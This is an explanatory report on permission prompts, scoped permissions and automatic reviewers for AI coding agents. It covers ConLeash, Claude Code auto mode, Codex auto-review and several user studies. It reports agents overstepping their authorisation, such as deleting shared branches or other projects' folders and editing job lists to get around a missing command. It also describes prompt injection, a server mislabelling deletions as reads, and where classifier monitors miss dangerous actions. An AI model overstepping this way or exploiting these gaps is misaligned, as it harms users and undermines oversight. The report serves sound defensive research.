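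The 31 reports are good evidence that uninformative prompts cause harm, but they can't show how often. People report an agent that wiped their files, but they have nothing to complain about when they read a prompt and refuse the action, so a collection like this will contain almost none of the cases where a prompt worked.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. These prompts give the user the least information. Prompts for file edits often include a diff, which shows the lines the agent wants to add and remove, and some agents present a plan.

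### Which features of a prompt help?

Long before AI agents, studies of security warnings found that people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that Android users paid little attention to the permissions that apps requested and often didn't understand them. But Salerno and colleagues cite studies, including Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings, for the finding that presentation affects how people respond. Other research on Android found that people's willingness to grant access depended on the context.

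These lessons apply only partly to AI agents. A browser reuses the same few warnings, so its designers can test and improve each one. An agent composes a new command each time, and the developer has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task.

The drop in Anthropic's experiment, the practitioners' accounts and the older research on warnings together provide fairly good evidence for asking less often. None of them establishes a safe number of prompts, and the host still has to ask about the right calls, as the example of the two guards shows.

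Some evidence also supports showing effects instead of commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Careful code review as a whole had no such association, which makes it more plausible that having something concrete to look at helps than that people who inspect diffs are just more careful in general. The 31 uninformative prompts in Zhong and colleagues' collection also support showing effects.

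The host should put the important facts where people already look. About a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check the file that a request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title. If Ana's agent is about to delete her thesis while clearing out temporary files, a prompt based on these habits might read:

> **Delete 1 file outside the project:** `/home/ana/thesis.docx`
> This can't be undone. No backup found.
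> Your request was: "Clear the build cache."

The first line gives the effect and the target. The middle line shows whether the action can be undone and how, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. This seems sensible, but none of these studies tested it, and the host can't always find out whether an action can be undone. The last line puts the action beside the request, because 67.3% of the respondents said they were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. A prompt for a temporary file would look different at a glance, which should slow habituation a little.

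Longer explanations are less promising. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip the agent's written reasoning or stop reading it early because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. The agent's explanation can also mislead the approver, as happened with simulated approvers in tests by Kodathala and colleagues.

For changes to files, the host can often avoid the prompt. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so a mistaken deletion can be undone before then. The host then needs to ask in advance only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other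 3, the user could still reject the changes.

This moves the user's attention to a review at the end, which can also be difficult. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large changes or changes across many files hard to review. Someone who accepts the whole list without reading it is no better protected than someone who clicks through every prompt, although they have one decision to concentrate on instead of hundreds.

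None of these studies includes an experiment that shows people the same dangerous commands in different prompts and also counts how many safe commands they refuse. Such an experiment wouldn't have to be larger than Anthropic's. With two groups of about 530 testers, one shown raw commands and the other shown descriptions of their effects, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 13.6% to 20%.

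## Can reusable permissions cut prompts without granting too much?

Developers would rather not approve the same call twice. Most hosts offer an "always allow" button, but it usually stores only the tool's name, as in the sales-folder example. If one tool both lists and deletes files, choosing "always allow" for a listing also approves later deletions.

Tying the permission to a project doesn't fix this. In Claude Code, a developer can make "always allow" apply only while the agent works in the sales project, but Li and colleagues point out that the tool can still search the whole home directory while the permission is active. Even so, 13 of the 16 participants in their user study said they clicked "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

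Exact matching, which OpenClaw uses, grants nothing extra but saves few prompts. To save more, a permission has to cover some calls the developer hasn't seen, and the host needs a way to decide which ones.

### How ConLeash compares two calls

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that checks each call on its way from the host to an MCP server. It describes every call by a boundary with four parts:

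$$\varphi = \langle l_i, l_o, \tau, E \rangle$$

- $l_i$ is the input scope, meaning where the data comes from.
- $l_o$ is the output destination.
- $\tau$ is the data's sensitivity.
- $E$ is the set of effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or executing.

The two locations can be an exact file, its parent folder, the local machine, the agent's own context (the text its model is working with), the internal network or the public internet. Some of these contain others. If $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no broader than", then

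$$\text{exact} \sqsubseteq \text{parent} \sqsubseteq \text{local}, \qquad \text{internal network} \sqsubseteq \text{internet}.$$

Sensitivity and effects are sets, so ConLeash compares them by inclusion. A permission to read and write covers a call that only reads. If a prime marks the parts of an earlier approval, that approval covers a new call only when all four of these conditions hold:

$$E \subseteq E', \quad \tau \subseteq \tau', \quad l_o \sqsubseteq l_o' \quad \text{and} \quad l_i \sqsubseteq l_i'.$$

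This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of permissions can't be ranked. For example, reading the whole disk into the agent's context has a broader input than sending one file to the internet, but sending the file has a riskier destination. Neither permission covers the other, so a user who approves one still gets a prompt for the other.

For each call, ConLeash then takes these steps:

1. It blocks the call if it breaks an absolute rule, which the user has written in plain language and no later approval can override.
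2. It finds the stored rules that cover the call and keeps the most specific ones.
3. If these rules agree, it follows them. If they conflict, or no rule covers the call, it asks the user.
4. It stores the answer as a new rule, with a scope that the user picks from a short list.

For a call that reads `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the list might include that file, everything in `/project/src/lib/`, or everything under `/project/src/`. It can also include an option to widen one of the four parts. Widening the folder doesn't change the effects, so a permission to read one file can become a permission to read many, but not to delete them.

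The folder patterns are essential because the four parts alone may not distinguish `/project/src/` from `/project/secrets/`. Both are folders on the local machine.

### From the project folder to the home folder

Li and colleagues' sales-folder example begins with a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's product inquiry. Before it starts, the user adds the absolute rule "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". The agent needs prices, so it searches the sales folder. The table follows the example, with some labels filled in from ConLeash's definitions:

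| Call | Input scope | Destination | Sensitive data | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search `/project/sales/` | Parent folder | Agent's context | No | Read | Ask; the user allows the parent folder |
| Search the same folder again | Parent folder | Agent's context | No | Read | Run |
| Search `/home/` | Local machine | Agent's context | Either | Read | Ask |
| Email a compressed private file from `/home/` | Local machine | Internet | Yes | Write | Block |

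The home-folder search has the same tool name, destination and effect as the approved search. But it fails on the first part because the local machine is broader than the parent folder, and any one failure triggers a prompt.

Suppose the user approves the wider search, and the agent then finds a private file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash passes the file's "sensitive" label on to the archive, so it blocks the email even if the user has already approved the email tool. It also labels the output of any executed program as sensitive, because it can't determine what the program did. This is safe, but it could easily block a developer from uploading a program they have just compiled.

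### What the tests of ConLeash measured

ConLeash's comparisons are exact, but they rely on inexact labels from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model reads the tool's description and the call's arguments and fills in the four parts, and then a fixed logic program decides. Li and colleagues advertise an overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call, but that covers only the logic program. The model takes another 4.69 seconds. They expect that computing labels in advance and reusing them would remove most of this delay, and a faster model would help too.

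The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 traces (recorded sequences of calls), which contained 3,538 calls to tools from 13 real servers. A language model wrote the traces and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash let 98.3% of the benign calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the escalations, including every call that exceeded an earlier approval. The escalations it missed each broke an absolute rule it couldn't express, such as "never add external attendees to calendar events", which depends on knowing which email domains are external.

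These rates are for single calls, and errors add up over a session. ConLeash got every decision right in 96.1% of single-server traces but only 82.6% of multi-server traces. Most of the errors were unnecessary prompts, which happened when the model labelled two similar calls differently.

The correct answers in this benchmark also came from simulating ConLeash's own kind of consent. The test therefore shows that the program applies its definition of a boundary reliably, but not whether users care about the same boundaries.

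A second test used 1,435 calls from 50 real sessions by six developers at two companies. The researchers labelled 291 of these calls as crossing a boundary that the developer had approved, and ConLeash found 278 of them (95.5%). In one session, an agent working in `projectA` deleted a folder in `projectB`. Tool-level "always allow" found no crossings. Claude Code's automatic reviewer found six, but it looks for dangerous commands and has no record of what the user approved.

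About one call in five crossed a boundary. If each crossing produces one prompt, a developer would see about six prompts in an average session of 29 calls. The true number is higher because this estimate leaves out false alarms and the first approval of each kind of call, but it is still far fewer than approving all 29.

The user study was much smaller, with 16 participants. Each did three short tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. These permissions let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In three further tasks, all 16 wrote absolute rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

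Li and colleagues argue that the frequent use of lasting permissions made people safer, because each permission was narrow and a prompt appeared at the moment of escalation. But they don't report how many of those escalations people refused in the study. If a person stops 17% of dangerous calls when asked, as in the early part of Anthropic's experiment, then finding 95.5% of crossings stops only about 16% of the dangerous ones, though "always allow" would stop none. Fewer prompts may also keep people more attentive, but nobody has measured this for ConLeash.

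Li and colleagues leave malicious servers out of their threat model, but ConLeash relies partly on the server's own description of a tool to work out its effects. A dishonest operator could describe a deletion as a read, and ConLeash might then run it under a read permission. Scoped permissions therefore need a trust registry to establish which servers' descriptions can be trusted.

### When people write the rules in advance

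ConLeash prompts for a rule when a specific call is waiting. People could instead set their rules before the agent starts, in terms of consequences they understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who don't work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for:

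- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused each action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. In the third, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

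| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s, including set-up |

The rules cut prompts by about 40% but blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review design, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time over 18 actions. A longer day should favour them, because people set them up only once.

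### Why the rules protected so little

Participants mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Here is what happened to the group's 245 overreaching actions:

| Rule | Actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the person approved | 66 |
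| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Broad "allow" rules, the obvious suspect, account for only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. People approved the other 133 themselves.

When asked about an overreaching action, people with rules also said yes more often (66.8% of the time) than people asked about every action (40.3%) or people with model review (46.1%). The difference held for each of the seven actions. For example, 73.9% of people with rules let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 35.3% of people asked about every action.

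Some of this could be because people who chose "never" saw no prompt for that category, which left a more permissive group to answer. But that can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the total in the table already includes the actions that "never" blocked, and 60.4% of all overreach still ran. Setting the rules, or seeing fewer prompts, seems to have made people more willing to approve. Perhaps they took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working and that the action was ordinary. Yan's experiment wasn't designed to find the reason.

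Choosing "ask" made sense in three of the categories, because each contained both required and overreaching actions. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything required. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" there, though, and 36 of the 70 private-data actions ran. The participants couldn't know in advance that no task would need their private data.

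These results have some weaknesses. An action outside the task isn't always unwelcome, and a good assistant might well call the airport. Leaving that action out lowers the approval rates to 60.7% with rules and 32.4% with approval of every action, but the gap remains. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group near the end, without random assignment. Among those assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points, slightly larger than the overall gap, although only 16 of them had written rules.

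The study's setting is a more serious limit. No real money or messages were at stake, the simulated day lasted about 11 minutes, and the four categories were very coarse. Developers with experience of agents might still write better rules. Yan's results also don't count against narrow rules such as ConLeash's, because participants couldn't write rules like "allow rides under $50".

Coarse categories also need software to sort tools into them. Yan built a separate classifier for this and tested it on tools that three people had labelled. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7%. The classifier uses only a tool's description, so it can't distinguish two calls to the same tool.

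Participants felt in control under all three designs, so a company that judged its permission system by user satisfaction would have found no problem with the weakest one.

### Predicting the next answer

If people won't write rules, software could learn their preferences from earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried this for decisions about sharing personal data. (A different Wu led the survey of developers about code review.) The researchers asked 205 people to each train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants chose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share".

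The prediction combines a language model with collaborative filtering. The model, o3-mini, receives the person's earlier decisions and facts such as age, education and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering predicts the person's next answer from the answers of people who responded similarly to earlier questions. The model also receives the filter's most confident predictions as extra examples, then makes the final prediction.

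| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% |
| All available decisions, from 4 to 16 requests | 85.1% |
| The same, counting only confident predictions | 94.4% |

A program that shared everything would be right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were "always share". Without any history, the model was slightly less accurate than this baseline, although it correctly refused some requests, which the baseline never would. A few answers did improve the model's accuracy, and with a full history it clearly does better than the baseline.

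The permission predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that the user wanted to refuse. Accepting only confident predictions reduces errors, but those covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to answer the other three-quarters.

The test was also easier than real use. Wu and colleagues tested predictions only against "always" and "never" answers, although on average about 55% of answers were one of the two "ask next time" options. Many participants in Yan's study chose "ask" nearly everywhere, which would have left almost nothing to predict from.

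The model was most accurate where mistakes matter least. It was right every time about sharing hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Its errors on payment details were mostly refusals to share data that people were willing to share, which is safer than the reverse. Accuracy also varied by person. The model made no mistakes for 12.7% of people, but it was right only 49.0% of the time, close to chance, for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

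All of this concerns sharing data. Preferences about deleting files may be less stable because they depend on the file and whether a copy exists.

### Turning one decision into a rule

A permission assistant can also generalise from a single answer. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed where researchers can swap assistants into the same agent. They compared six assistants that involve the user in different ways, across three scenarios with three simulated users. Yan describes one of the six as turning a decision about one case into a broader rule. The simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

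In an example from Brigham and colleagues, an agent that manages someone's inbox receives a message asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and only the user knows which. If the user approves, that answer is consistent with at least three rules: send reunion details to this address, send reunion details to anyone who asks, or send this person anything they ask for. The first is by far the safest, but the approval alone doesn't rule out the others.

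No assistant did best in every scenario. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and model help could reduce the user's mental effort, but designers had to allow for realistic behaviour such as approval fatigue. Because the users were simulated, these comparisons are more useful for finding a design's weaknesses than for predicting how people will use it.

The designs differ most in what they keep from an answer. Suppose Ana has approved one email that sends the weekly report to Dana:

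| Design | What the host keeps | Later emails that need no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole call | Only the identical email |
| Tool-level "always allow" | The tool's name | Any email to anyone |
| ConLeash | The scope Ana picks, such as files in `reports/` to Dana | Later reports to Dana |
| Yan's categories | Nothing; Ana set the rule beforehand | None under "ask"; all messages and public posts under "allow" |
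| Prediction from past choices | One more example for the model | Whatever the model expects Ana to approve |
| Rule from one decision | A broader rule based on this case | Depends on how the assistant generalises |

ConLeash looks the most useful for this task, mainly because Ana chooses the scope herself. She could still pick the widest option each time to stop the prompts, so the host should list the narrowest first.

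### When is a past approval evidence of a preference?

An approval is evidence that someone wants an action only if they would probably have refused an action they didn't want. By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies the odds that the action was wanted by

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wanted})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{unwanted})}.$$

If people approve everything, this ratio is 1 and their approvals carry no information. Yan's study and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands give rough values. The calculation below treats required and routine actions as wanted, and overreaching and dangerous ones as unwanted:

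| Setting | Approve wanted | Approve unwanted | An approval multiplies the odds by | A refusal divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 10 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic, after 50 prompts | 97% | 95% | 1.02 | 1.7 |

If the chance that a person wanted an action starts at 50%, one approval raises it to 70% in Yan's study and 53% in Anthropic's. After 50 prompts, an approval barely changes it. The Anthropic rows are approximate because they mix testers with ordinary users, but the difference between approvals and refusals is large enough to hold despite this.

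A host that learns from users' answers should therefore give a refusal much more weight than an approval. Ten approvals from someone who clicks by habit are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because that person approves the tenth email for the same reason as the ninth.

People may not stick to even a considered answer. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about examples of each kind of action. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions to which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may have given in. A system that learned from the later answers would treat both cases the same way.

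Preferences also depend on how well the agent has behaved. When the imaginary assistant in Wu and colleagues' study asked for data it didn't need, the share of people who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, and the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%. The rise in "never share" is the better evidence because it happened even though people had fewer chances to pick either option, since only five of the 20 questions included unneeded data. A permission given before an agent's mistake may no longer reflect what the person wants, and a host could reasonably ask again after the person undoes something the agent did.

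The recorded choices also include people's mistakes. Participants who wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on these answers learns to overshare too, which raises its measured accuracy because the test compares its predictions with what people chose, not with what the task needed.

The best case for reusing an approval is a low-stakes action with the same target as before, from someone whose answers have been consistent and who had time to read them. Even then, it is safer to suggest a rule than to infer one silently. Yan proposes that a system notice repeated approvals for the same recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone, while messages to anyone new still trigger a prompt. After Ana's third report to Dana, the host might ask:

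> **Send files from `reports/` to dana@example.com without asking?**
> This would have covered your last 3 approvals.
> It won't cover other recipients or folders. It ends on 31 December.

The second line helps Ana check the rule against cases she remembers. The expiry date limits the damage if she approves the rule out of habit, although ConLeash's current rule language can't express a time limit. The host should also keep the permission in a list where she can withdraw it. Michael and Roesner found that few research systems clearly allow this. If the agent changes its plan, the limits should stay the same, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. For example, if Dana's mailbox is full, Ana's permission doesn't allow the agent to send the report to Dana's personal address.

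## Can an automatic reviewer replace the prompt?

Reusable permissions avoid prompts only for calls that resemble earlier ones. For a new kind of call, the host can have a second language model decide instead of asking the developer. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. In Anthropic's tests, it stopped far more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts did, but there is no good evidence that it can match someone who reads every request carefully.

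### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for agents that take too much initiative or misjudge what an action will affect. In one case adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

Claude Code now handles each call in this order, stopping as soon as a step settles the matter:

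1. It applies the developer's allow, ask and deny rules. It suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one for any Python program, because they would keep the most dangerous calls away from the reviewer.
2. It lets read-only actions and most file edits inside the project folder run. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can review these edits later through version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and most MCP calls, to a classifier, a model that only allows or blocks. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
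4. If the first stage says to block, the model considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tools' results, which might contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic tried leaving both in, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. Without them, however, the classifier can't verify much. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. A separate program scans tool results for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

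The classifier also needs a list of safe destinations. According to Anthropic, the default list contains only the working folder and the online repositories linked to it. A developer or administrator can add domains, storage buckets and services by describing them in ordinary sentences. This list is a trust registry, but a language model interprets it, and its entries need no version numbers or hashes. An entry allows the agent to send data to a service but does not authorise it to delete anything there. Claude Code ignores any such list in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise mark unsafe destinations as trusted.

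A specific enough request from the user can lift many of the blocks. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "clean up the repo" is too general to do so. No request can lift a "hard deny" rule, and the built-in one covers sending data to outsiders. The user can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". Anthropic warns that this instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a deny rule is safer.

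When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action. An unattended run has no one to prompt, so Claude Code originally ended the run at this point. It now refuses the call and lets the agent continue. Claude Code also refuses any call for which the classifier returns no verdict.

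### Who has it by default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A September copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual mode, which prompts the developer, as the default for Enterprise plans, API keys and cloud providers.

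As of 24 November, Claude Code 2.1.283 and later starts interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code in auto mode on every plan and provider. Older versions do so only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Unattended runs and programs built on Anthropic's SDK start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Developers who had already set a different default in their own settings keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

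### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from actions in real sessions by Anthropic's employees. It is also the least precise, with nine misses out of 52 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

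In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

What these rates mean in practice depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier stops about 8 of the 10. With a 0.4% false-block rate, it also stops about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, then

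$$\text{share of blocks that are justified} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

Here, about one block in six is justified. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the share would be one in 49. A developer who had to examine every block would soon stop taking them seriously. But a false block usually only makes the agent retry, so a low share of justified blocks is tolerable.

The same example shows what the second stage is for:

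| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 |
| A person, asked about every action | 1.4 | 300 |

The second stage avoids about 800 interruptions and lets through one more dangerous action. The last row uses the testers' 13.6% refusal rate and the 3% of prompts that users refuse in ordinary work. These rates come from different tests, so the row is only a rough comparison.

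An automatic review is also much cheaper than an interruption. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even loss for a prompt is at least about $14,700, as calculated earlier. If a review costs one cent (an assumption) and catches 83% of harmful calls, its break-even loss is about $120.

### The classifier and the testers

In August, Anthropic published the classifier's results on the commands it had planted in front of 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), however long the session had been. Anthropic also counted the cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed, from which the full table follows:

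| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tired person is a poor second check on this classifier. Asking these testers about everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 5% of the commands the classifier allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so the two seem to have trouble with some of the same commands.

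Anthropic reports no false-block rate from the test that produced the 89% figure, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate from March is for an earlier version running on an older model.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode under more hostile conditions. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. When Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to, it caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

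The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the two changes would bring their miss rate to about 8%, so the improvement seems real. However, the 7% figure does not give the miss rate in ordinary work, where few actions are deliberate attacks.

### The comparison of real sessions

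Anthropic also looked at actual use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, on how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, for instance for deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

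Real harm matters more than planted commands, but this comparison isn't randomised because users chose their own mode. Many people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, which would raise the rate of harm in manual mode even if prompts protected them well. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, giving them more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison the other way.

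Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two equally dangerous modes look different. Suppose that each mode had the same number of sessions and that 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts that would rule this out. To settle the question, it would have to assign modes at random and compare harm across all sessions.

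### Prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automatic reviewer.

This result is weak evidence about auto mode's classifier. With all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. In Codex, the rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with the reviewer, a much larger effect, although the sandbox may account for part of it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

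A zero in one set of tests doesn't mean attacks are impossible either. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published later in August. They succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. These samples are tiny, but even one success shows the true rate isn't zero.

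### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable figures in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April, they tested auto mode on tasks where it is easy to overstep the user's permission. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many targets it might cover and how much was at stake. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names.

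Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 253 actions that changed something. The researchers compared each with a fixed list of what the request authorised:

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed anyway | Authorised actions | Blocked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, never sent | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

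The file edits are a weakness of step 2. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs, and Claude Code allowed the edit because the file was in the project folder. This part of the result depends on the set-up, because the files stood in for real systems. On a real cluster, deleting a job from a local list usually wouldn't cancel it. The problem is more realistic for teams that keep their server configuration in project files, where an edit can take effect at the next deployment.

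The 70.3% is harder to dismiss because the classifier did review those actions. It often missed them even when the request was explicit, so vague wording doesn't seem to be the main cause. It was also worse at stopping one precise deletion than a sweeping one. Across all actions, including file edits, auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised ones when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this trend. The trend is still consistent with a classifier that reacts to large operations but can't check who owns a particular job, because it never receives the tool results that show ownership.

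The PocketOS deletion was a precise one of this kind. Auto mode's current rules cover much of what happened, such as searching for other credentials after a failed login, or deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. But the classifier might not have applied them in time.

As Ji and colleagues stress, the 81.0% and 70.3% figures do not contradict the 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected mistakes from everyday work. Their study also tested only one model, ran each request only once, used imitation command-line tools, and evaluated a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. A language model labelled the actions, and a person agreed with 44 of the 50 labels checked.

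The most practical result may be that auto mode made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. For requests like these, a developer gains more by naming the exact targets and giving the agent a credential that can't access anyone else's resources.

### Codex and Qwen Code

In Codex, the sandbox comes first, and a separate Codex agent reviews only the calls that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes the reviewer without granting new permissions. MCP calls reach the reviewer only if their labels or the developer's settings require approval, so a false label could let a call bypass the reviewer too.

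The reviewer also receives more information than Claude Code's does. Its input includes the tools' results and the agent's visible messages, and it can occasionally look something up itself, so it might discover that a job belongs to someone else. But planted instructions can also reach it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, leaving 720 that would each have required a prompt under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

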